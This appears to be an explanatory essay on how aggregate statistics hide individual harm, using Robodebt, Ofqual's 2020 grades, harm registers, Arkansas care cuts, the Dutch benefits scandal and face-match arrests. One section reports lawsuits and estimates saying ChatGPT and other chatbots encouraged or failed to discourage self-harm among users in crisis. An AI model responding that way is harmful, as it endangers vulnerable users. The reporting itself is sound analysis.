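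In a simplified case with invented figures, Tom earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and then loses his job. For the other 13 fortnights of the year he earns nothing and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Tom reports his earnings correctly, gets the full A$500 each time and owes nothing. Years later, the department gets a single figure of A$26,000 from the tax office and averages it:

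$$\text{averaged income} = \frac{26{,}000}{26} = 1{,}000 \text{ a fortnight}$$

$$\text{benefit due} = 500 - 0.5 \times (1{,}000 - 100) = 50 \text{ a fortnight}$$

$$\text{debt} = 13 \times (500 - 50) = 5{,}850$$

The scheme also added a 10% penalty to debts, which officials called a "recovery fee", so Tom could face a demand for A$6,435.

Tom did earn an average of A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. But the law set his benefit by his actual earnings in each fortnight, so that people would get help when they had no money. Averaging treated half of his wages as income from the months he was out of work. If his employer had reported the dates he worked, the software could have averaged over those 13 fortnights and found no debt, but employers did not have to give a period more precise than the financial year.

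Averaging is certain to give the right result only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. Professor Peter Whiteford of the Australian National University analysed government data for the Royal Commission and found that almost nobody with earnings had completely stable income while Robodebt ran, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. Many people also received benefits for only part of a year, as Tom did. Averaging can also miss real overpayments. Suppose a woman on the same benefit all year earns nothing one fortnight and A$200 the next, and reports none of it. The department overpays her by A$50 every second fortnight, or A$650 over the year. Her averaged income is A$100 a fortnight, which is too low to reduce her benefit, so the software finds no debt.

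### The reversed burden of proof

Averaging would have done much less damage if the department had used it only to decide whose file to read. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the result. Tom would need payslips from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Some employers had closed or would not help, and some recipients did not want a former boss to know they had been on benefits.

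The department also made it hard to reach anyone. The Royal Commission found that officials deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Many letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that people no longer checked. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of recipients made contact, so officials could have predicted that the software would average the income of most of the others. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system, had a debt based on averaging.

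Some people who received Robodebt notices had logged on and confirmed their annual income because the figure was correct. The department did not warn them that it would use their answer to calculate a debt, and the notice it then sent did not explain the calculation.

### What officials knew

At the start, Robodebt's designers overlooked the people affected, much as critics of aggregation would expect. They consulted no outside welfare organisation, and nobody tested the online screens on recipients. Their plans relied on totals. The department had found 866,857 possible overpayments over three financial years, and the government expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years. But a mismatch in the data is not necessarily an overpayment, and the Royal Commission thought the old reviews had probably already recovered most of the money recipients owed. Someone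 who saw only the totals could easily have thought a large sum was still owed.

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers and policy staff at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging did not fit the law. In February 2015, officials told two ministers in a briefing that the plan would need new legislation. By early March, the proposal for the Cabinet mentioned neither averaging nor the need for legislation, and it falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change.

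In September 2016 the department began sending 20,000 notices a week, about as many as the number of files it used to review in a year. By December, newspapers and social media were reporting many individual cases, including families who got a debt notice at Christmas and a young man who had died by suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, wrote to the minister and explained why averaging gave wrong results. The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point. Ministers defended it instead, and it ran for almost three more years.

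Public attention to individual cases did not stop Robodebt. The Royal Commission found that the human services minister, Alan Tudge, used information about individual benefit recipients in the media to distract from the scheme's problems and discourage criticism, and it called this an abuse of power.

Recipients also won individual cases. The tribunal that heard benefit appeals repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt, but the government kept using it for everyone else. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the federal judge Jonathan Beach gave the final figures. The government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them.

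### Redress, and who answered for it

In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone, and in 2020 it agreed to cancel those that relied on averaging. A class action led to a first settlement of about A$112 million in 2021. The Royal Commission then published many thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The claimants used them to allege that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. In June 2026, Justice Beach set the first settlement aside and approved a new one, which added A$475 million in compensation to the earlier payments.

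The new settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. Beach said many deaths connected to the scheme had been documented. *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices gave evidence to the Royal Commission. Jenny Miller and Kath Madgwick had lost their sons, Rhys Cauzzo and Jarrad Madgwick. According to Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, Beach thanked both women for their fortitude when he approved the settlement, and criticised officials as "insulated and detached" from the consequences of what they did.

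Most claimants can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment, which may bring much more but requires evidence of loss. The fixed payment is A$1,750, or A$1,000 if the government recovered nothing from the claimant or the claimant really owed as much as it recovered. One claimant objected that people in severe hardship had been the least able to get medical help or keep records at the time, so the assessment again required them to prove something they could not. The objection is fair, but people with poor records can still take the fixed payment, and those whose money the government took do not have to prove any loss to get it. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* schedules the fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027 and the first individual payments for mid-2028. People whose debts the department calculated from pay details they had sent in receive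 no payment.

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC): five officials and Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister. In March 2026, the NACC found that two of the officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, according to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*. It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services in 2015, while they were preparing the proposal for ministers, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during its 2017 investigation of the scheme. The NACC made no finding of corruption against Morrison or the other three officials. It referred nobody for prosecution, because key admissions from its investigation are not admissible in a criminal trial.

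### Why teachers' grades needed adjusting

The British government cancelled England's summer exams in March 2020 because of the pandemic. It told Ofqual to make sure that students still got grades and that the national pattern of results was similar to earlier years. Ofqual described what followed in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), an interim report published with the results.

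In each subject, teachers gave every student the grade they thought the student would most likely have achieved, and ranked the students. Ofqual asked for the ranking because research suggests that teachers are better at comparing students than at predicting grades. Overall, the teachers' A-level grades were much higher than any year's real results. The share of A* grades, the highest, would have risen from 7.7% to 13.9%, and the share at B or above from 51.1% to 65%.

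Teachers' predictions can be too high overall even when each one is honest. In interviews, almost all of the teachers told Ofqual that they had predicted how a student would do on a good day. Suppose that each of ten students has a 70% chance of an A and a 30% chance of a B. The best single prediction for each student is an A, but on average only seven of them would get one. A regulator that wants a realistic total must therefore lower about three of the grades without knowing which students would have got a B.

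Ofqual had another reason to adjust the grades. Some schools were more generous than others, and there had been no time to agree a common standard. A student with cautious teachers would have lost out to an equally good student whose teachers were optimistic.

### How Ofqual calculated a grade

Ofqual's model worked on each subject in each school separately. Leaving out some refinements, it had four steps:

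1. Take the school's past results in the subject, as the share of students who got each grade.
2. Adjust those shares if this year's students had done better or worse in earlier exams than the school's past students. For A-levels, the earlier exams were mainly GCSEs, which students take at 16.
3. Give out the resulting grades in the order in which the teachers had ranked the students.
4. Turn each student's position into a notional mark, and set grade boundaries for the whole country that keep national results close to those of earlier years.

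The first two steps amount to one formula:

$$P_k = c_k + r\,(p_k - q_k)$$

Here $c_k$ is the share of the school's past students who got grade $k$. The number $p_k$ is the share of this year's class who would get grade $k$ if they did as well as students nationally with similar earlier results, and $q_k$ is the same figure for the school's past students. The number $r$ is the proportion of students whose earlier results Ofqual could find.

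In an invented class of ten, Leila is the best chemistry student her school has had in years. Her teachers give her an A* and rank her first. Nobody at the school got an A* in chemistry in the previous three years. Ofqual has earlier results for everyone, so $r$ is 1.

| Grade | School's past results | Expected from past students' GCSEs | Expected from this class's GCSEs | Predicted share | Students out of ten |
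|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | 4% | 7% | 3% | 0 |
| A | 10% | 12% | 15% | 13% | 2 |
| B | 30% | 24% | 25% | 31% | 3 |
| C | 40% | 30% | 27% | 37% | 3 |
| D | 20% | 30% | 26% | 16% | 2 |

The class is due three tenths of an A*, which rounds to none, so Leila gets an A. (The last column rounds the running total from the top down.)

Her own GCSE results did count, but only as part of the class's. Suppose they were so good that half of all students nationally with results like hers go on to get an A*. Leila alone then accounts for five of the seven percentage points in the fourth column. But the formula takes four points off because the school's past students were expected to get A*s 4% of the time and got none.

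She isn't the only one to lose a grade. Her teachers had proposed one A*, two As, three Bs, three Cs and a D, which are higher grades than the last column allows. The students they ranked first, third, sixth and ninth each drop one grade, and the other six keep the grade their teachers gave them.

Ofqual knew that its model was unreliable for small groups, so it gave more weight to teachers' grades if a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, counting current and earlier classes together. In a real class of ten, this might well have saved Leila's A*. Ofqual would not have made this allowance for a class of sixteen with the same percentages, even though 3% of sixteen is still less than half a student.

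### How accurate the grades were

Ofqual tested its model by using it to predict 2019 results, when students had sat exams. In 51 of the 55 A-level subjects it tested, the model came within one grade of the real result for more than 90% of students. Ofqual considered this broadly comparable to how consistently examiners mark. For GCSEs, the model reached the same standard in only 12 of 22 subjects, though in English and mathematics more than 99% of predictions were within one grade.

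"Within one grade" is an easy standard. Predicting a C for every student would meet it for everyone who got a B, a C or a D, which is most students. The figures for A-levels also leave out schools with fewer than ten students in a subject, where the model had the least data. Since no teacher had ranked the students of 2019, the tests ranked them by their exam marks. Teachers in 2020 could not know how students would have ranked in exams that never took place, so the tests probably made the model look more accurate than it was that year.

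When the A-level results came out on 13 August, about 39% of grades were lower than the teachers had proposed. Ofqual accurately reported that 96.4% of final grades were the same as the teachers' grade or within one grade of it. In Leila's class, four of the ten students lost a grade, and all ten were within one grade of what their teachers had proposed. But a student can lose a university place over a single grade. Nationally, at least 35% of A-level grades were exactly one grade lower than the teachers' grade.

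On 17 August, Ofqual reversed its decision and gave each student the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one. Leila would have got her A*. A student whose cautious teachers had proposed a B, when more optimistic ones would have proposed an A, still got a B unless the model had calculated a higher grade. The change left in place much of the unfairness between schools that the model was meant to remove, but it was the only quick remedy that lowered nobody's grade.

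In December 2020, Ofqual published a study of "outliers", the students for whom its model would have been unreliable. Ofqual's *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020*, which introduces the study, describes an outlier as a student who is unusual within her school, for instance because her earlier results are unlike anyone else's there. Ofqual apologised for the distress that the results had caused and said that outliers had been a concern throughout the model's development. So it had foreseen that students like Leila could get unreliable grades, but except in small classes it still gave them the calculated grade first. Cen and Raghavan's right to be an exception would have required Ofqual to check such students beforehand. Ofqual could have identified many of them from earlier results it already held, and could have asked their schools for more evidence.

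### "Your algorithm doesn't know me"

Students protested in London that weekend, one holding a placard that read "Your algorithm doesn't know me". Ofqual's interim report had concluded that its analyses of demographic and socio-economic groups showed no evidence that the process had introduced bias. Ofqual and the protester could both be right, because Ofqual's checks were on groups. It had looked for a model that did not systematically affect students with particular protected characteristics, such as race or sex, and then compared how groups did with how they had done before.

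A model that reproduces the past will tend to pass a test that compares its results with those of earlier years. If poorer students got lower grades in 2019 and the calculated grades of 2020 show the same gap, the process has introduced no new bias between richer and poorer students. Ofqual was right to check this. But the model was most likely to give too low a grade to strong students at schools with weak records, and they are not a demographic group. Some of them would also have had weaker classmates whose calculated grades were higher than their exam grades would have been, so the errors would cancel out in any average.

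The choice of groups matters here too, because one gap between types of school did widen. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools, which charge fees, and by 2 points at comprehensives, which are state schools that do not select by ability. This is probably partly because teachers' grades, which were generous, counted for more in small classes, and these are more common at independent schools. The rule was a sensible way to handle small numbers of students, and it could widen the gap without anyone at Ofqual intending it.

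The placard can also support a demand for more information about each student. A better model could have used Leila's own GCSEs, mock exams and coursework, and her grade would have depended less on her school. But the grade would still have been a prediction from other people's results. If half the students with records like hers get an A*, the model has to give A*s to all of them or to none, or choose between them in some other way.

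Leila's other demand is to be judged on work that she has done. An exam meets this demand even if examiners make mistakes and are no more accurate than the model. A bad exam mark depends at least partly on her answers, and she can ask for them to be re-marked. The calculated grade would have been the same whatever she might have written. The eyewitness in the blue bus case has much the same advantage over the statistics.

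### How far aggregation was to blame

If Parliament had changed the law to allow Robodebt's averaging, Tom's debt would have been legal, but he would still have had to repay money he had received when he had no income. So the method was bad whether or not it was lawful. Holmes made a similar point in the preface to her report. She had expected to find out how a "patently unreliable methodology" became government policy, and was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public.

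If the department had averaged incomes only to choose which files to review in the old way, few people would have been given false debts. This suggests that the reversed burden of proof did at least as much harm as the averaging.

Even if ministers had acted on the warnings of December 2016 and January 2017, many people would still have received false debts. The online system had produced averaged debts for 99,404 people by late January, and earlier versions had produced more. But most of the 433,000 people who received false debts probably got theirs later. Officials' inability to see the individuals behind the numbers is a weak explanation for these later debts, because officials had newspaper stories, tribunal decisions and a letter explaining the error. Some officials also misled the people checking the scheme.

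Aggregation is more to blame in the A-level case than in Robodebt. No one has shown that Ofqual hid its method or ignored legal advice, and it published a long account of the model on the day of the results. Ofqual had no exam scripts, and the government wanted a national pattern of grades like that of earlier years. Under those conditions, any method would have had to lower many of the teachers' grades without good evidence about which students deserved it. But politicians chose to ask for that national pattern, and they could have accepted higher grades from the start, as they did four days after the results. Ofqual chose to rely on each school's past results, which is why the error fell on students like Leila.

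The English government reversed its decision within four days, while the Australian government took almost three years from the first wave of public complaints. Part of the reason may be how the errors reached people. All the A-level students got their results on the same morning and could compare them with their teachers' expectations and with each other's results. They also had schools and parents to speak for them. Robodebt letters arrived over several years, to people who often didn't know anyone else who had received one, and some of them had told nobody they were on benefits.

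## Recording harms to individuals

Researchers, volunteers, lawyers and public inquiries collect cases like those of the Robodebt recipients so that people with the same problem can find each other and others can see that the problem exists. Which cases they collect depends on how they define harm.

### Kinds of data harm

A data harm is an injury to a person or group that results from the collection or use of data. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms into five types, two of which matter most here. An allocative harm occurs when a system denies someone a resource or an opportunity, such as a benefit, a job or a loan. A representational harm occurs when a system demeans or misdescribes people. Joan suffered an allocative harm when the agency stopped her rent money. She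 arguably also suffered a representational harm, because a fraud department had a record describing her as hiding a lodger.

Shelby and colleagues define both types of harm by their effects on groups. An allocative harm, for example, withholds things from historically marginalised groups. Their definition would exclude a well-paid man who loses a mortgage because a credit agency confused him with his cousin. Anyone who keeps a record of harms to individuals needs a broader definition that counts a wrongful denial no matter who suffers it.

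Contesting an error also harms people, even those who win. It can mean hours on the phone, a hunt for old payslips and months of worry. Joanna Redden, co-director of the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University, points out in Scientific American's *The Harm That Data Do* that a legal challenge can take years while a family is in crisis. An error table does not show this harm, and Shelby and colleagues have no separate category for it, though they do include the extra effort some groups must make to get a system to work for them.

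### "Data violence"

The information scholar Anna Lauren Hoffmann uses a stronger term, "data violence", in *Data Violence and How Bad Engineering Choices Can Damage Society*. Hoffmann adapts the legal scholar Dean Spade's idea of administrative violence to cases that engineers tend to call accidents. Google's photo software tagged a Black developer and his friends as gorillas, Facebook suspended Native Americans for using their real names, and airport scanners flagged transgender travellers as threats. Hoffmann calls these cases violence because they result from "choices that implicitly and explicitly lead to harmful or even fatal outcomes".

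In *Toward a Critique of Algorithmic Violence* (Bellanova, Irion and colleagues, 2021), a discussion among six researchers, the legal scholar Kristina Irion objects to this use of "violence". She asks whether the word should be kept for algorithms that are intended to cause harm and do, with other words for unfairness and exploitation. She adds that if nearly every use of data is violent, critics have no non-violent alternative to recommend. Rune Saugmann, another of the six, replies that YouTube helped extremism spread although Google intended no harm. He thinks the term is valuable because it draws attention to practices that the traditional meaning of violence excludes.

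Saugmann is right that intention is a poor test, since it would exclude nearly every case in this section. But Hoffmann's point about responsibility can be made without the word, for example by saying that an airport kept using scanners after learning whom they flagged. The word is also little help in keeping a record, because it covers both a mistagged photograph and a death.

### Who keeps the records

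*Data Harm Record* (Redden, Brand and Terzieva, 2020) is a running list of harms from big data systems, kept for the Data Justice Lab. It began with examples from earlier studies and news reports. Redden's summary in The Conversation, *Six ways and counting that big data systems are harming society*, sorts the harms into targeting of vulnerable people, misuse of personal information, discrimination, data breaches, political manipulation, and errors in data or systems. In 2008, for example, American Express lowered a man's credit limit because other people who used the same shops had poor repayment records.

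The AI Incident Database (AIID) is larger and has formal rules. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors decide whether it belongs. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. An example of a near harm is a bank employee stopping a customer from sending money to a scammer who has cloned a relative's voice. The editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

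Atherton and McGregor also tell editors to describe the harmed party by the narrowest accurate class, and to add a name only when it is useful and appropriate. This protects people's privacy, but it also means the database would probably list Joan as a "benefit claimant", roughly as the agency saw her.

Joan's case probably wouldn't be listed in an AI incident database. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that a harm must pass. Someone has to detect it, recognise AI as a cause, keep a record and report it, and then the database has to pick up the report and find it within scope. If half of the harms that reached each filter passed it, only one in 64 would be listed. Joan's case might fail at the second filter, because a letter asking for payslips may not mention software.

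Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the AIID, drawn from 5,866 submissions. Only 123 named contributors had sent 84% of the submissions. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) adds that the sources are almost all in English and that the media prefer surprising or controversial stories. The Algorithmic Justice League, an American campaign group, does not depend on journalists and invites people to describe their own experiences in its *Harm Report* form.

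| Record | Who enters cases | What counts | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Harm Record | Researchers at one university laboratory | Harms that someone has already documented | Cases nobody has written about |
| AI Incident Database | Volunteers submit, editors decide | Alleged harm or near harm in which AI played a necessary part | Slow or diffuse harms, and those outside English-language news |
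| Court files | People who sue, and their lawyers | Facts that bear on a legal claim | People without a lawyer, and disputes that settle early |
| Public inquiries | Witnesses and officials | Whatever the government's terms of reference cover | Schemes that never became a scandal |

Courts and inquiries deal with far fewer systems than the two registers do, but they can force an agency to hand over documents.

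### Home care hours in Arkansas

Nurses in Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care a severely disabled person needed each week. The state then introduced an algorithm that set the hours based on a questionnaire, which nurses helped people complete. Officials defended the algorithm as fair and objective. They were right in the sense that two people with the same answers would get the same hours.

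In 2018, the technology news site The Verge reported that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. Legal Aid of Arkansas helped seven people sue, and Redden reports that six of them had lost more than 30% of their hours. In statements to the court, plaintiffs described going without food and staying in soiled clothes.

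Those statements showed what the cuts did to people, but not that the algorithm was wrong. A state may choose to spend less on care, so even a cruel cut isn't necessarily a mistake. Evidence of an error emerged after the plaintiffs' lawyer, Kevin De Liban, obtained information about the algorithm through a court order. The Verge reported that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people. Nobody could have seen the error in a list of hours, because an allocation of 32 hours is plausible, and nobody looked for it until seven people complained.

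In May 2018 a judge ordered the state to stop using the algorithm. The department refused, the judge found it in contempt, and it gave up the algorithm later that year.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For years the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. It stopped their childcare benefits and demanded back what it had paid, sometimes tens of thousands of euros over a small mistake on a form. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the authority had used a risk-scoring model in which not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. The scandal became public in 2018, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

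When ministers decided in 2020 to compensate the victims, they expected several thousand, but 44,000 people received money. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose seven sources said that at least 20,000 of the recipients had not been victims. Each of these people had received at least €30,000, for a total of at least €600 million.

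The disagreement is about whether the tax authority wrote to parents before stopping their benefits. The government treated parents as victims if it had not, because they then had no chance to prove their innocence. Officials assumed that the authority's records of these letters were incomplete, so they believed parents who said they had received none. In 2026 the government's auditors confirmed that the records existed and were accurate. The ministry did not explicitly deny NRC's findings, but it said that nobody could know how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), the ministry will not ask for the money back.

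Ministers had good reason to lean towards believing parents, because the state had spent years disbelieving honest ones and an undeserved payment does less damage than an undeserved debt. But NRC's sources said the extra cases delayed help for genuine victims. Parents' testimony is the best evidence of what losing the benefit did to their families, but it is much weaker evidence of whether a particular letter arrived ten years ago.

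Some families lost their children as well as their money. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) describes Gerda and Jürgen Deceuninck, whose two daughters, aged 12 and 13, had recently come home from a foster family. The government had promised to review the files on all children taken into care, but then decided not to for the time being. In 2022 Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, compared victims of the scandal with similar families and found that child protection services had not intervened more often with the victims. That is good evidence about the scandal's average effect, but it doesn't show whether a wrongful debt contributed to the removal of the Deceunincks' daughters.

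In autumn 2026 redress was still unfinished, and parents were still being harmed by having to contest errors, now within the scheme meant to compensate them. According to the government's half-yearly report, 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), officials had completed nearly all the full assessments and were working through claims for further damages. Parents could also take such claims to a separate foundation, SGH, where they waited 180 days before anyone started on their claim, according to a newspaper report cited in Moinat's (2026) parliamentary question, *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*. In October the government sent parliament a bill to clarify the steps and deadlines (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*).

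### Arrests after a face match

Police use face recognition to search a database for the faces most similar to one in, say, a shop's security video. Even a very accurate system will return the wrong people if the database is large. For example, a system that wrongly matches one face in a million will return about ten innocent people when it searches ten million photographs. If the culprit isn't in the database, everyone it returns will be innocent.

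Police departments answer that a facial recognition match is only a lead. In 2020 James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, said that the software used alone would fail to solve the case 95 to 97% of the time, which was a reason for detectives to investigate further. The case of Robert Williams showed that this further investigation could be inadequate.

Detroit police arrested Williams in January 2020 outside his home, in front of his wife and young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Someone had stolen watches from a shop, and the software had matched a blurry image of the thief to Williams's old driving licence photo. A detective put the photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen only a video of the theft, and she picked Williams. Her choice added almost no independent evidence, because the software had selected his photo for its resemblance to the man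 in the same video. The police made this mistake in how they used the software's result, so an accuracy figure for the software would not have revealed it.

By 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented Williams, had counted more than a dozen wrongful arrests of this kind, according to Mengesha and colleagues. The true number is presumably higher, because defendants may never learn that a face match led police to them, and some innocent people plead guilty.

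### People in crisis and chatbots

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated the percentages of users who show signs of crisis in a given week. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts two of the percentages into numbers of people, and the remaining one can be converted the same way.

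| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The categories overlap, so adding the numbers would count some people more than once. OpenAI calls such conversations extremely rare, which is accurate for the percentages but a poor description of over a million people. The company also warns that it has to accept some false positives to find the real cases. If its detector wrongly flagged one user in 5,000, those errors would account for 160,000 of the people counted in any row.

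The figures don't show that ChatGPT made anyone's condition worse. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that 3.8 million American adults made a suicide plan in 2022, so any service this large will have many users in danger. Talking to ChatGPT may have helped some of them.

The families who have sued say that ChatGPT left their relatives worse off. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him over several months, and that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm while the conversations continued. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both counts come from the same chat logs, and both could be right. The lawsuit also concerns what OpenAI did after its software flagged one boy's messages, which the percentages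 don't show.

Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November 2025. Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle similar suits. Settlements may help families sooner than a trial would, but they leave no ruling on whether the chatbot caused the harm.

Mengesha and colleagues, writing in 2026, still had to rely on OpenAI's October figures, and Google had not published equivalent figures for Gemini by May. They extended OpenAI's figures to all chatbots and estimated that Americans had about 4 million chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 conversations. By these estimates, the rate of bad responses fell from 60% to about 33%, but the number rose.

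Those rates are probably much too high. They appear to come from OpenAI's tests on conversations chosen to be difficult, and OpenAI says error rates in these tests do not represent ordinary use. The direction of change is more believable than the totals. For comparison, the AIID's matching entries for 2025 included six cases involving individual people.

### What a list of cases can establish

None of these lists has a denominator, meaning the number of times people used the system or the system made a decision. The number of cases on a list is the product of three things:

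$$\text{recorded cases} = \text{uses} \times \text{harms per use} \times \text{share of harms recorded}$$

If a list has ten wrongful arrests one year and twenty the next, the software may have become less reliable, police may have run twice as many searches, or journalists may have paid more attention. The news site The Record reported that police searches with Clearview AI, a widely used face recognition product, doubled in 2023. Comparisons between companies have the same weakness. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, links OpenAI to more of them than any company registered with the US financial regulator except Alphabet. OpenAI's products may be unusually harmful, or they may appear in more reports because hundreds of millions of people use them and reporters watch them closely.

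Mengesha and colleagues point out that a steady bias cancels out in a comparison between two years. If a register always records 2% of harms and its count doubles, harms have doubled too. An analyst who can estimate the growth in use can then work out whether each use has become more dangerous. A steady bias is doubtful for registers built from news, since journalists' interest in AI has hardly been constant.

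A list can still prove that a kind of harm happens, which is enough to refute an official who denies it. If its entries are true, it also gives a minimum number of cases. A well-documented case can show how the harm came about, as the Detroit line-up case did, but causes are often less clear. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025), who help to run the database, say that some uncertainty about the cause and extent of harm is unavoidable.

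How much evidence of harm is needed depends on the decision. A dozen wrongful arrests involving face recognition are enough to justify a rule that police need independent evidence before they arrest someone, because the rule places little burden on police and would be sensible even if the errors were rare. Deciding whether police should give up face recognition would also require knowing how many crimes it helps to solve and how often police arrest the wrong person without it.

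A single case sometimes leads to the missing total of how many times a system was used. When Detroit settled with Williams in 2024, it paid him $300,000 and agreed that officers would no longer arrest people on a face match alone, or on a line-up that followed directly from one. It also agreed to audit every case since 2017 in which police had used face recognition to get an arrest warrant.

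## Whether seeing individuals changes decisions

Robert Williams's arrest led Detroit to change its rules, but newspaper stories about false debts did not make Australian ministers stop Robodebt. The argument that aggregation hides the people harmed assumes that officials tend to neglect harm because they see numbers instead of people, as does Raji's wish for names and faces on dashboards. Psychologists have tested this assumption for decades, mostly by asking people to give money to charity.

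### Identified and statistical lives

The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished identified lives from statistical lives in a 1968 essay, *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*. He wrote that if people read that a six-year-old girl needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas, they will swamp the post office with small donations. But if they read that hospitals will deteriorate without a new sales tax, and that slightly more patients will die, few will send money. The girl is an identified life, while the patients are statistical lives because nobody can yet say which of them will die.

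When Joan's manager sets the cutoff, the 800 people it will wrongly flag are statistical lives. By the time anyone can identify Joan as one of them, the manager has already made the decision that harms her.

The psychiatrist Robert Lifton used the term "psychic numbing" for people's lack of emotional response to the mass deaths at Hiroshima. The psychologist Paul Slovic uses it more widely for the way feeling levels off as numbers grow, so that 300,000 deaths seem hardly worse than 200,000. Lee-Robbins and Adar (2026), in *Evaluating Affective Objectives*, mention two possible reasons. People may be unable to picture so many victims, or may avoid feeling compassion for a crowd because it would be painful and expensive.

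People also respond to proportions. Small (2010) reports that people value saving one life much less when the population at risk is large. This could matter at Joan's agency, which can describe the same 800 errors as 4% of correctly paid claimants or as 80% of the people flagged. If managers react to proportions as donors do, the choice of percentage may affect them more than a photograph would.

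### Rokia and the millions

*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) reports the best-known experiments. An experimenter approached 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania, paid each $5 for filling in an unrelated survey, and gave them a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to the charity Save the Children. Half the letters had a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger, and said that any gift would go to her. The other half gave statistics, such as food shortages affecting more than three million children in Malawi.

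Before reading the letter, half of each group also got a short lesson on how people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics.

| Letter | Average gift without the lesson | Average gift after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Rokia | $2.83 | $1.36 |
| Statistics | $1.17 | $1.26 |

The lesson made people more consistent, but only by making them less generous to Rokia. In another experiment, with 159 people, Small and colleagues added a third letter with both Rokia's story and the statistics. People gave an average of $2.38 after reading the story alone, $1.14 after the statistics alone, and $1.43 after both. The statistics seemed to cancel most of the story's effect.

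The letters differed in more than whether they showed a person. Five dollars might feed Rokia for a while but would do very little for 11 million hungry Ethiopians, so donors who gave less in response to the statistics may have been thinking about what their money could achieve. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) reports an earlier, cleaner test. Players who had kept their money could give some to players who had lost theirs, whom they knew only by number. They gave more when someone had already drawn the number than when the draw was still to come. People also gave more toward a house for a needy family when told that the charity had already selected the family than when told that it would do so later.

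### How much of the effect survives

In 2016 Lee and Feeley combined 41 results on the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to help a specific victim more than anonymous ones. They found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying the victim and helping. Gifts in the Rokia experiment typically varied by about $2 from person to person, so a correlation of 0.05 would mean a difference of about 20 cents, compared with the $1.66 difference in the table. The effect was most reliable for a single victim, especially a photographed child in poverty who bore little responsibility for it.

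Even 20 cents may be an overestimate. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same results and found signs that researchers had published positive findings more readily than null ones. After they corrected for this, the correlation fell to 0.002, which would amount to less than a cent.

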